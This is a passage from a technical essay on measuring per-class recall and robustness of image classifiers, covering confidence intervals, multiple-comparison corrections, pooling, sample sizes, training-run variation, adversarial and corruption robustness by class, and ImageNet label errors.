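Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many images. In the invented road test, the intervals are 33% to 47% for cyclists, 88% to 92% for pedestrians and 97.7% to 98.3% for cars. They are far from overlapping, so the order of the three classes is reliable.

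### Why the lowest observed recall is too low

Suppose a model has a true recall of 80% on each of 1,000 classes, and the test set has 50 images per class. No class is weaker than the others, but some will score lower by chance. The lowest observed recall will typically be 60%, and nearly nine times in ten it will fall between 56% and 62%. Averaging over the worst ten classes helps only a little, since their mean recall will still be about 64%.

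The class with the lowest score is usually both hard to classify and unlucky in its test examples, so its score tends to understate its true recall. Statisticians call the same effect at the top of a ranking the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes it in companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best result, which then tends to perform worse than it did in the test. In medicine, *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) notes that when a patient subgroup is picked for its extreme result, the estimate is biased towards being too extreme, and its ordinary confidence interval contains the true value less often than it should.

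The 16% recall on "screen" reflects a real weakness. If the true recall were 80%, the chance of 8 or fewer correct answers out of 50 would be less than one in a billion billion, so even the worst of 1,000 classes would not score that low by luck. But a class at 62%, in a model whose other classes are around 80%, may have scored lower only by chance.

Sampling error inflates measures of spread too. In the example with no true differences, the highest observed recall will typically be 96%, so the class gap will be about 36 points when it should be zero. The standard deviation will be about 5.7 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that several common summaries of group differences have this upward bias, and that it is worst when some groups are small. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, they give the size of the bias exactly:

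$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

A tester can therefore estimate the sampling variance of each recall, average these variances over the classes and subtract the result. A bootstrap interval around the uncorrected figure doesn't solve the problem, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues propose an estimator that removes both layers. On a dataset of adults' incomes, differences between groups that looked statistically significant with the usual measures were no longer significant after the correction.

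### Choosing weak classes on one half of the data

The simplest remedy is to split each class's test images at random into two halves, then use one half to choose the weak classes and the other to estimate their recall. Bad luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the second half gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen classes. In the example above, the class with the lowest recall in the first half would have a recall of 80% on average in the second.

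Splitting the test set makes each per-class figure less precise. Half of an ImageNet class is 25 images, and 20 correct out of 25 gives an interval of 61% to 91%. Cross-fitting recovers some of the precision by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the two results. If the two halves lead to different classes, the average describes the selection procedure rather than any one class.

Berman and colleagues also distinguish the true value of the selected option from the true value of the best option. Splitting estimates the first. When applied to weak classes, it estimates the recall of the class that looked worst, but another class may truly be worse. The result is therefore a slightly optimistic estimate of true worst-class accuracy.

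Splitting isn't always worthwhile. *Valuing Winners* reports simulations in which cross-fitting did best when the options were similar and the uncorrected figure did best when they differed a lot. The same should hold for classes. If one class is far below all the others, it will come last in almost any sample, so its ordinary recall has little selection bias.

Collecting new images of the suspect classes is better still, if the developers can get them. Labelling 500 new images for each of five suspect classes takes 2,500 labels, whereas bringing all 1,000 ImageNet classes up to 500 images would take 450,000.

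### Testing many classes at once

Selection also undermines significance tests. In the example where every true recall is 80%, about 49 of the 1,000 Wilson intervals would miss 80%. About 31 of these intervals would lie entirely below 80%, and a tester could wrongly report those classes as significantly weak.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, 5% becomes 0.005% per class, so $z$ rises from 1.96 to 4.06 and the intervals become roughly twice as wide. The interval for a class that scored 60% grows from 46–72% to 33–82% and now includes the true 80%. The interval for "screen" grows to 4–45%, so that class remains clearly weak.

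Corrected intervals are simultaneous, meaning that the chance that all 1,000 contain their true values is at least about 95%. A reader can therefore look up any class, including the worst one, without correcting again for having chosen it. The intervals also bound the true worst-class accuracy, which lies between the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. For the ResNet-50, the true worst-class accuracy is at most 45%.

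A tester can check whether a class differs from the rest by comparing its recall with the recall on all other images combined. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does this for groups of patients, with Wilson intervals for the individual rates and a Bonferroni correction for the comparisons. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for medical imaging, uses the Holm–Bonferroni method instead. This method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It controls the same error rate as plain Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences.

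A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every class the tester looked at. Someone who scans the recall of 1,000 classes, tests the five lowest and corrects for only five tests has made 1,000 comparisons. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing groups to test after inspecting the results, and their toolbox lets users set a minimum group size instead.

A stricter test will also miss more of the weak classes, especially small ones. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that the power to detect differences dropped sharply as patient subgroups became more specific, and that the tests were poorly calibrated in very small subgroups. "No significant difference" on 20 images is therefore very weak evidence that a class is fine. The interval is more informative than the test result because it shows how poorly the model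 could still be doing on that class.

### Borrowing information from other classes

Partial pooling moves each class's estimate towards the average of all classes, and moves it further when the class has few images. The basic formula is

$$\text{pooled estimate}=w\times\text{class recall}+(1-w)\times\text{average recall},\qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance in true recall across classes, estimated from the data, and $d$ is the sampling variance of this class's recall. Suppose the average recall is 80% and true recall has a standard deviation of 10 points across classes. A class that scores 60% on 50 images then has $w = 0.68$ and a pooled estimate of about 66%. If the classes don't truly differ, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero and every estimate moves to about 80%, which is the right answer in the earlier example.

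Pooling alone may not reduce error much. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested it on results for Microsoft's language model phi-4, using 9,324 questions of 34 types. They already had grades for all the answers, so they could repeatedly draw samples of 932 questions, about 27 per type, and compare each method's estimates with the true accuracies. The ordinary estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pooling towards a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used how many earlier models had answered each question correctly and which types of question belonged to the same benchmark.

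For image classifiers, an older model's class recalls should help to predict a new model's, since Benz and colleagues found that different networks tend to be weak on the same classes. The classes could be grouped by superclass.

Pooling has a serious drawback for safety purposes because it overstates recall for a class whose true recall is exceptionally low. With the same assumed average and spread, the pooled estimate for "screen" would be nearly 30%, above the top of its Wilson interval. The formula assumes that true recalls follow a bell curve, on which a class this far from the average would be very rare. Pooled estimates are useful for ranking many small classes, but they should appear beside the raw recalls and never replace them.

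### How many examples support a claim

A tester who wants to claim a recall of at least 99% can work out the sample size in advance. If the true recall were 99%, the chance of 299 correct answers in a row would be $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. With a lower recall it would be smaller still. So 299 examples without a miss support the claim "recall is at least 99%" with 95% confidence. In general, for a required recall $R$ and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the number of examples without a miss is

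$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln R}$$

To make the claim for ten classes jointly, Bonferroni reduces $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.005, and each class needs 528 examples.

| Claimed recall | One class | Each of 10 classes, jointly | Each of 1,000 classes, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 51 | 94 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 104 | 194 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 528 | 986 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 5,296 | 9,899 |

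ImageNet's 50 images per class are too few to support a joint claim of 90% recall on every class, even for a model that classifies every image correctly.

A test that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A model with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting 299 out of 299. A model with a recall of 99.9% on each of ten classes has about a 0.5% chance of getting through all ten tests of 528 images without a miss. Larger tests can allow a few misses. For a single class, one miss in 473 examples or two in 628 also support a claim of 99% recall. The tester has to fix the test size and the number of permitted misses beforehand, because adding images after each failure until the model passes would raise the chance of wrongly passing a model above 5%.

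The denominator of a reported error rate also needs checking, because it may include examples from other classes. Phan and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a system such as a quadcopter could reach an unsafe state, and reported false-negative rates of 0.0007 or less. They divided the missed unsafe states by all test states, including the safe ones. If 5% of the test states were unsafe, a rate of 0.0007 would mean that the network missed 1.4% of the unsafe states, for a recall of 98.6%. A confidence interval for that recall should use only the number of unsafe test states.

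Establishing a gap between two classes takes more data than the gap's size might suggest. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that establishing a 5-point gap between two equally large groups with 95% confidence takes about 11,900 examples, assuming the largest possible variance. With error rates of 10% and 15%, the same formula gives about 1,570. A conventional test needs about 680 images of each class for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between recalls of 90% and 85%.

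### When the images are not a random sample

All these calculations assume that the test images are independent and represent the images the model will be used on. Video frames are often not independent. If the 200 cyclist images in the road test came from 20 rides, ten from each, and results within a ride had a correlation of 0.3, the images would carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval for cyclist recall would then widen from 33–47% to about 28–53%. Corrections for such clusters exist, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual one, based on the normal approximation, gave poor intervals on small test sets.

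Unrepresentative images are a bigger problem, because collecting more of them doesn't help. If all the cyclist images come from sunny days, adding more like them only gives a narrower interval for recall on sunny days. Kawano and colleagues showed the same problem with people's ratings of chatbot responses. They sampled responses that users had rejected about twice as often as the others. The bias remained as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) similarly warns that comparisons between groups may be invalid under selection bias unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the data were selected.

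### Variation between training runs

The intervals so far treat the test images as random and the model as fixed. But training is also random, because a random seed determines things like the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds can produce models with different class recalls, and a large test set doesn't reduce this variation.

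Research on differentially private training shows how much the number of test examples can matter. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. The usual method computes a gradient for each example, which is used to adjust the network's weights to reduce the error on that example. It then shrinks any gradient above a set size (clipping) and adds random noise to the total. The parameter ε measures the privacy loss, so lower values mean stronger protection.

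Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) reported in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that the accuracy lost through private training falls mainly on rare and difficult classes. They cut the training images of the digit 8 in MNIST from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model then had a recall of 97% on "8" and 99% on "2", while one trained with differential privacy had 77% and 98%. Clipping without noise gave 93% on "8". They proposed that a rare class produces larger gradients, so clipping removes more of its influence, and that noise easily obscures the few examples it has in each training step. They found a similar pattern on photographs of plants and animals, but private training was so slow there that they completed it with only one group of settings.

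Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, questioned whether privacy itself caused the gaps between classes. They trained 50 models at each privacy level on CIFAR-10 with balanced classes. At ε = 8, overall accuracy stayed between 77% and 81%, but class recalls varied so much from seed to seed that it was unclear which class was worst. In some runs, the model rarely predicted "cat", with about 82% precision and 45% recall. Since cats and dogs are easily confused, a model that underuses one label tends to overuse the other. Class recalls varied much less among non-private models that stopped training early, at about the same overall accuracy.

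Averaging the network's weights over the course of training removed most of this variation. "Cat" was then the worst class at every privacy level. With the variation reduced, Berrada and colleagues found that the private model had larger gaps than an ordinary model with 93% accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy was similar to that of ordinary models with the same overall accuracy.

Part of the dispute is therefore about which comparison to make. Matching the models on overall accuracy helps to isolate the cause. But a developer who adopts private training gives up the 93% model, and the people who depend on the weak class bear the full loss in accuracy. The two studies agree on very rare classes. When Berrada and colleagues kept only 10% of the cat images for training, the private model never predicted "cat", despite an overall accuracy of about 75%.

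In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested a suggestion by de Oliveira and colleagues that unequal accuracy losses from private training mostly disappear when developers tune the training settings for the private model. Private training significantly widened accuracy gaps on four of six datasets. Tuning narrowed the gap on two of those four and eliminated it on one. It did not help on MNIST with a reduced class 8, the only one of the six datasets on which they compared classes rather than groups of people. Unequal losses are therefore a risk of private training but not inevitable, so developers need to measure them on their own data.

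A claim about a training method needs several runs, which can be combined in two ways. Suppose one run has a recall of 45% on cats and 80% on dogs, and another has the reverse. Averaging each class's recall over the runs gives 62.5% for both, which suggests that neither class is especially hard. Averaging the worst-class recall of each run gives 45%, which is what users of either model would get on its worst class. A claim about one finished model needs only that model's results, but those results don't carry over to a retrained version, even one trained with the same code.

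### Reporting checklist

- Give the number of test images and a 95% Wilson interval for each class recall.
- State how many classes the test covered, and use simultaneous intervals for any class singled out because of its result.
- Estimate the recall of weak classes on images that played no part in choosing them.
- Correct the variance or standard deviation of class recalls for sampling error.
- Show raw recalls beside any pooled estimates.
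- For a minimum-recall claim, fix the sample size and permitted misses before testing.
- Describe how the images were collected, including any that share a source such as a patient or a video.
- Say whether the results describe one model or a training method, and for a method give the number of runs and the spread of each class recall.

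## Measuring robustness class by class

The earlier sections mostly report recall on clean, or unperturbed, images. To measure robustness by class, a tester perturbs the images of every class in the same way and recalculates each class's recall. The perturbations can be adversarial, or they can be ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and camera noise.

### Attacking every class with the same strength

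The tester first sets a limit on how an attacker may change an image. A common ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps (8/255). An ℓ2 limit caps the combined size of all the changes, so the attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels. Results under the two limits are not comparable.

The attack method matters just as much. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by the full amount allowed in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2022) reports that the same network had a robust accuracy of 28.9% under FGSM but only 3.3% under 20-step PGD, both at 16/255. The method, size limit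 and number of steps therefore have to be the same for every class, or a class may look weak only because the attack on it was stronger.

The resulting table should give clean recall and robust accuracy for each class. An image the model already misclassifies also counts as wrong under attack, because the attacker can leave it unchanged. Clean recall minus robust accuracy is therefore the share of the class's images that the attack can flip from right to wrong.

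Repeating the test at several perturbation sizes is useful because a strong enough attack makes every class fail, which removes the class gap. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 40-step PGD at a perturbation size of 0.03, or about 8/255. Its average error was 94.1%, with a standard deviation across classes of 4.7 points. An adversarially trained version had an average error of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The ordinary model's error varied less across classes only because it was high in almost all of them.

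An attacker may also want to push images into a class. Someone trying to make a car brake for no reason, for example, needs a harmless object to look like a pedestrian. *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, 2024) measured movement both out of and into each class for adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10. Under a PGD attack with no particular target, the models classified "deer" correctly least often and mislabeled many images from other classes as "cat". Attacks aimed at a specific wrong label succeeded more often when that label was "cat" than when it was "deer". A full report therefore needs two figures per class, one for how often an attack moves its images out and one for how often it moves other images in.

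### What adversarial training does to each class

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with adversarial training, then attacked both versions with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Clean error is 100% minus clean recall, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

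| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Correctly classified images that the attack flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 73% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% | 68% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% | 59% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 54% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% | 45% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% | 41% |
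| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% | 38% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% | 36% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 37% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 30% |

With ordinary training, the robust error was 100% for every class. Adversarial training reduced it to 34.3% for cars and lowered their clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Cats lost the most clean accuracy, 23.5 points, and gained the least robustness, with a robust error still at 82.7%.

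Clean errors only partly explain why the adversarially trained model does poorly on cats under attack. Among the images it classified correctly, the attack could flip 73% of the cats and 30% of the cars. Classes also rank differently by clean recall than by robustness. The model made more clean errors on dogs than on deer, but deer were easier to attack.

These figures come from one model per training method, and the paper reports clean error for "cat" as between 32.8% and 34.8% in different places, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number. On a larger network, "dog" had the highest clean error (26.2%), but "cat" again had the highest robust error (77.2%). On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean error rose from 6.1% to 19.8% on the digit 8 and from 2.7% to 6.2% on the digit 1. Xu and colleagues also found large gaps with ℓ2 training and with randomized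 smoothing, a defense with a mathematical guarantee that classifies noisy copies of an image.

### Whether ordinary training has the problem too

Xu and colleagues call the gaps between classes after ordinary training negligible, but Benz and colleagues disagree. Their network with ordinary training classified 92.9% of all CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 83.7% of the cats.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as negligible, since Xu and colleagues' data show the same thing. Their ordinary model's clean error rate is about six times as high on cats as on cars. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, which gives 95% Wilson intervals of 9.5% to 13.4% for cats and 1.1% to 2.8% for cars, so chance can't explain the difference. The gap looks small only because the model makes few errors on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Cui and colleagues found class recalls from 16% to 100% after ordinary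 training, a gap too large to call negligible.

Researchers agree that the gaps are wider in absolute terms after adversarial training. In experiments by Benz and colleagues, accuracy on clean images for the weakest CIFAR-10 class was about 9 points below average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained model's accuracy on that class was more than 30 points below its average of 48.8%.

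Ordinary and adversarially trained models are also weak on largely the same classes. Benz and colleagues found similar patterns of class recall in an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Five adversarially trained ImageNet models resembled each other more closely than ordinary models did, with similarities above 0.92, compared with above 0.88. An ordinary model's class recalls are therefore a useful first guess at where a robust version will be weak.

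### Whether the gap grows only because errors grow

Adversarial training increases clean errors overall. If it tripled every class's error rate, the gaps between classes would also triple, without disproportionate harm to the hard classes. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility, and their results give it some support. The error rate on cats was 6.3 times that on cars before adversarial training and 5.7 times after it.

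The table below uses all the classes. The first three rows are calculated from the class errors that Xu and colleagues published, and the last comes from Amerehi and Healy. All figures are for clean images.

| Test set and network | Average class error | Standard deviation across classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 5.8% to 16.2% (×2.8) | 2.8 to 9.2 points (×3.3) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | 5.5% to 14.2% (×2.6) | 2.4 to 7.3 points (×3.1) |
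| SVHN, PreAct-ResNet18 | 4.4% to 11.7% (×2.7) | 1.1 to 4.1 points (×3.7) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20.9% to 32.2% (×1.5) | 15.7 to 17.8 points (×1.1) |

If all errors had grown by the same factor, the two factors in each row would match. On the small datasets, the spread grew somewhat faster than the average error, so the general rise in errors explains most of the wider gap but probably not all of it. On ImageNet, the spread grew more slowly than the average error, partly because a class with an error rate of 84% can't have that rate grow 1.5 times. The ImageNet spread still rises from about 14.7 to 16.7 points after correcting for the sampling error from having 50 images per class. Bad labels can't fully explain the rise, since Amerehi and Healy found a similar one (12.8 to 15.2 points) with a corrected set of labels.

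A better test would compare the adversarially trained model with an ordinary model of the same clean accuracy, as Berrada and colleagues did for private training. But that would only show what caused the uneven increase in errors. Replacing an ordinary model with a robust one still adds 235 errors per 1,000 cats and 43 per 1,000 cars, whether or not the increase was proportional.

### Why a robust classifier can sacrifice the hard class

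Xu and colleagues answered the question with a theoretical model in which the gap widens even though the average clean error barely changes. The model has two equally common classes whose values each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with a wider spread for the hard class.

The simplest version has a single feature. Suppose the hard class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier picks a threshold $t$ and predicts "hard" for anything above it. The average error is lowest where the two curves have the same height:

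$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{t-2}{2}\right)=\varphi(t+2)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve. The solution is $t=-0.34$, which is closer to the easy class because the hard class spreads further.

Now let an attacker move any example by up to 1. The attacker will always move it towards the other class, so hard examples shift down by 1 and easy ones shift up by 1. Minimising robust error is therefore the same as minimising ordinary error on two classes with means of +1 and −1:

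$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{t-1}{2}\right)=\varphi(t+1)$$

The solution is now $t=0.24$, so the threshold has moved towards the hard class.

| Threshold | Clean error, hard class | Clean error, easy class | Robust error, hard class | Robust error, easy class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (best without an attacker) | 12.1% | 4.8% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| 0.24 (best with an attacker) | 18.9% | 1.3% | 35.2% | 10.8% |

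The threshold moves because the easy class is more tightly packed. After the attacker's shift, the easy class's curve is twice as high as the hard class's at −0.34. Raising the threshold slightly from there therefore corrects about two easy examples for each hard one it misclassifies, and the average robust error keeps falling until the threshold reaches 0.24. The average drops from 25.3% to 23.0%, so a training method that minimises it favours the higher threshold, even though the hard class's error rises both with and without an attacker.

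Xu and colleagues proved the same result for linear classifiers with any number of such features, as long as the attacker's shift is smaller than the distance from each mean to zero. Adversarial training raises clean error on the spread-out class and lowers it on the compact one.

In their experiments, however, adversarial training raised clean error on every class, including cars. To account for this, they added to their model many features that are useful but fragile, because the attacker can shift each one by more than the difference it makes. An ordinary classifier uses these features but a robust one has to ignore them, so clean error rises on both classes, and more on the hard one. This version is closer to what happens in real networks, although it is still a linear model of two classes.

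### Rare classes and larger perturbations

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, point out that the model of Xu and colleagues depends on specific choices of means, variances and attack. They study two Gaussian classes with equal spread, where one may be more common than the other, and separate two effects of robust training. The first is lower clean accuracy on both classes, because the classifier has to give up fragile features. The second is a shift of errors from the common class to the rare one, which happens only when one class is more common.

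The second effect can be very large. One of their examples has four strong features and 48 fragile ones, with a common class about 7.4 times the size of the rare class. The best ordinary classifier has an error rate below 0.1% on both classes. The best robust classifier misses 50% of the rare class but has an error rate below 0.1% on the common class. If the classes were the same size, the same formulas would give the robust classifier an error rate of 2.3% on each. The robust classifier has little evidence left once the fragile features are gone and the attacker has weakened the strong ones, so it relies more on which class is common.

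Class imbalance can't explain the results on CIFAR-10, where all classes have the same number of images. Those classes must differ in some other way, as they do in the model of Xu and colleagues. But both mechanisms could apply in a dataset where the hard class is also the rare one. The theory also has limits. Hu and colleagues found that class imbalance plays a fundamentally different role when the data contain more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce.

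Ma and colleagues asked what happens when developers train against larger perturbations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at sizes from 4/255 to 16/255. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet-50 under an FGSM attack at 16/255:

| Size used in training | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
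| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Training against larger perturbations raised average robust accuracy but lowered it for the two weak classes, as in the one-feature example. Someone who looked only at the average would choose the model with the lowest robust accuracy on cats. Ma and colleagues also proved that, for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes and under conditions on the classes' spread, the variance of robust accuracy across classes increases with the perturbation size used in training.

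FGSM is a weak attack, however. Under 20-step PGD at the same size, the average rose from 3.3% to 23.9% between the smallest and largest training sizes. The standard deviation across classes also rose, from about 2.6 to 12.4 points, but it fell from 79% of the average to 52%. Whether the stronger training made the classes less equal therefore depends on whether one measures the spread in absolute terms or relative to the average.

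### Scoring classes without an attack

The same problem of measurement affects *GF-Score*, which compared 22 adversarially trained models, 17 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. It scores each class without running any attacks. For an image $x$ with the true class $y$, the score is

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\times\;\max\{p_y-\max_{j\neq y}p_j,\;0\}$$

where $p_j$ is the model's confidence in class $j$, between 0 and 1. The score is therefore zero if the model is wrong, and otherwise grows with its lead over the next most likely class. According to the theory behind the method, an attacker needs an ℓ2 perturbation at least as large as the score to change the prediction. The class score is the average over the images of the class, and the overall score is the average of the class scores weighted by class size.

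The score complements attack results but can't be compared directly with them, because it is a lower bound on a distance, while an attack gives an upper bound on the share of images that survive. The guarantee also assumes that the generative model producing the images imitates the real data well. A model's confidence can also make its score misleading. On the public ranking RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 models listed as Wu2020 and Augustin2020 have nearly the same robust accuracy (73.7% and 72.9%), but their scores are 0.105 and 0.488. *GF-Score* can rescale the confidences with a temperature setting, which it chooses so that the scores rank the models as closely as possible to their order by clean accuracy. This raised the rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10. The class scores discussed here are from before that adjustment.

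"Dog" was the weakest class in the four CIFAR-10 models where "cat" was not. "Automobile" had the highest score in ten of the CIFAR-10 models. Two of the ImageNet models scored 0.000 on "viaduct". Since any correctly classified image has a positive score, these models must have been wrong, or right by a very small margin, on practically every viaduct even without an attack. "Viaduct" was also the weakest class of a third model, so viaducts may be hard to classify, or the generated images of them may be poor.

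Sample size also limits how precisely these scores can be measured. With 1,000 images per class, *GF-Score* guarantees each CIFAR-10 class score to within 0.069 and the gap between two classes to within about 0.14, with 95% confidence. Three of the models have a gap smaller than that. With 50 images per class, as in the ImageNet validation set, the same formula guarantees class scores only to within 0.41. These bounds are conservative, but small differences between ImageNet classes are still weak evidence that the classes differ in robustness.

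### Whether more robust models are more unequal

*GF-Score* concludes that more robust models tend to have larger differences between classes. Its data support this for the class gap but not for the Gini coefficient, which measures differences relative to the average. The table gives rank correlations across the 17 CIFAR-10 models, calculated from the published scores. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

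| | Class gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score in *GF-Score* | +0.90 | −0.81 |
| Robust accuracy on RobustBench | +0.60 | −0.67 |

More robust models have wider gaps between classes in absolute terms but are more equal relative to their average. The five ImageNet models show the same tendencies. Part of the correlation between robustness and the class gap is built in, because a model with low confidence has low scores for every class and can't have a wide gap. The second row avoids some of this by using a separate measure of robustness, and both correlations are weaker there.

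Neither measure shows how well the weakest class is protected. Among these models, those with higher overall scores usually protect it better, and the rank correlation between the overall score and the lowest class score is +0.93. For example, Augustin_WRN_ext has a wider gap than Rice2020 (0.319 versus 0.200), but it scores 0.335 on cats, its weakest class, while Rice2020 scores 0.231 on trucks, its strongest. Augustin_WRN_ext is therefore the better choice for protecting the weakest class, despite its wider gap.

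This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that training against larger perturbations lowered robust accuracy on cats. They changed only that setting, while the models in *GF-Score* also differ in size, training data and method. A better model can improve every class, even if stronger adversarial training of a given model shifts errors onto the weak classes.

### Blur, fog and other corruptions

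Most cameras will be exposed to fog and motion blur far more often than to attacks. The standard tests for such corruptions, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, contain corrupted copies of the usual test images. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. A tester can calculate each class's recall for every type and level, then report the class's average recall, its lowest recall and the corruption that caused it. The 75 corrupted versions of an image are not independent, so the sample size for an ImageNet class's confidence intervals is still only 50 images.

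Testing a model against adversarial attacks does not replace this test. Amerehi and Healy found that adversarial training made their ResNet-50 more robust to PGD attacks but raised its average error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 71.4%.

The weakest class can also change with the corruption. Benz and colleagues tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C and found that "dog" was the weakest class under most corruptions, by a clear margin with frost and pixelation, although "cat" was the weakest under attack. With Gaussian noise (random speckle), recall on frogs was very high because the model also labeled many other animals and objects as frogs. A tester who looked only at recall would have concluded that noise hardly affects frogs, and would have needed to check the precision of "frog" to see the problem.

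Medi and colleagues found a more stable pattern in adversarially trained models. Across 17 types of corruption, the classes that were weak on clean images remained the weakest, and "cat" still attracted the most false predictions. But the weak classes were "bird", "deer" and "dog", not "cat", possibly because these models overuse the label "cat", which raises recall on cats and lowers precision. The formula they give for class accuracy is the one-against-the-rest version, which can't average below 80% with ten classes. Their charts go much lower, so they probably plotted recall.

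More recent work suggests that, under corruption, models tend to mistake each class for a few particular others. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) measured this for three networks. At very low contrast, a ViT-B/16 gave the same wrong label for about 58% of its errors on a class. For a ResNet-50 under strong blur, the figure was only 15%, but the errors were still 3.6 times as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly. Listing the main confusions under each corruption is therefore as useful as listing them for clean images. The list could show, for example, whether fog makes a model mistake cyclists for pedestrians or for empty road.

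Per-class results are still scarce for the large pretrained models that many developers now start from. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests models including CLIP and DINOv2. It reports, for example, that glass blur lowers zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4 points, but that average doesn't show which classes lost the most.

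## Finding out why a class is weak

A table of per-class recall shows which classes are weak but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. More training images, for example, won't help a class whose test labels are wrong. The labels are the best thing to check first, because checking them doesn't require a new model and a labelling fault can be mistaken for almost any other cause.

### Checking the labels

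The creators of ImageNet searched the web for each class name and asked crowd workers whether the images they found contained that object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many labelling faults to this process, because the workers judged one proposed label at a time without knowing the other classes. New annotators reviewed 10,000 of the images and found that more than a fifth showed objects from several classes. Models scored over ten points lower on those images, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers counted the label of any object in the image as correct.

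The most thorough audit so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), in which trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 validation images with the help of model suggestions. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images deserved more than one label. An error rate of 12% amounts to six of the 50 images in an average class, and it means that even a model that always answered correctly would score at most about 88% on the original labels. ImageNet-C reuses these images and labels, so a class that looks weak in fog may also have wrong labels.

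To re-score a class, a tester takes the images $X_k$ whose original label is $k$ and counts a prediction $f(x)$ as correct if it is in the set $L(x)$ of accepted labels for that image:

$$\text{re-scored accuracy of class } k=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)\in L(x)\right]$$

The tester has to decide how to handle images that have no valid label. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer on them as correct, while the 2026 audit leaves them out. If 10 of a class's 50 images have no valid label and the model is right on 20 of the other 40, the class's accuracy is 60% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

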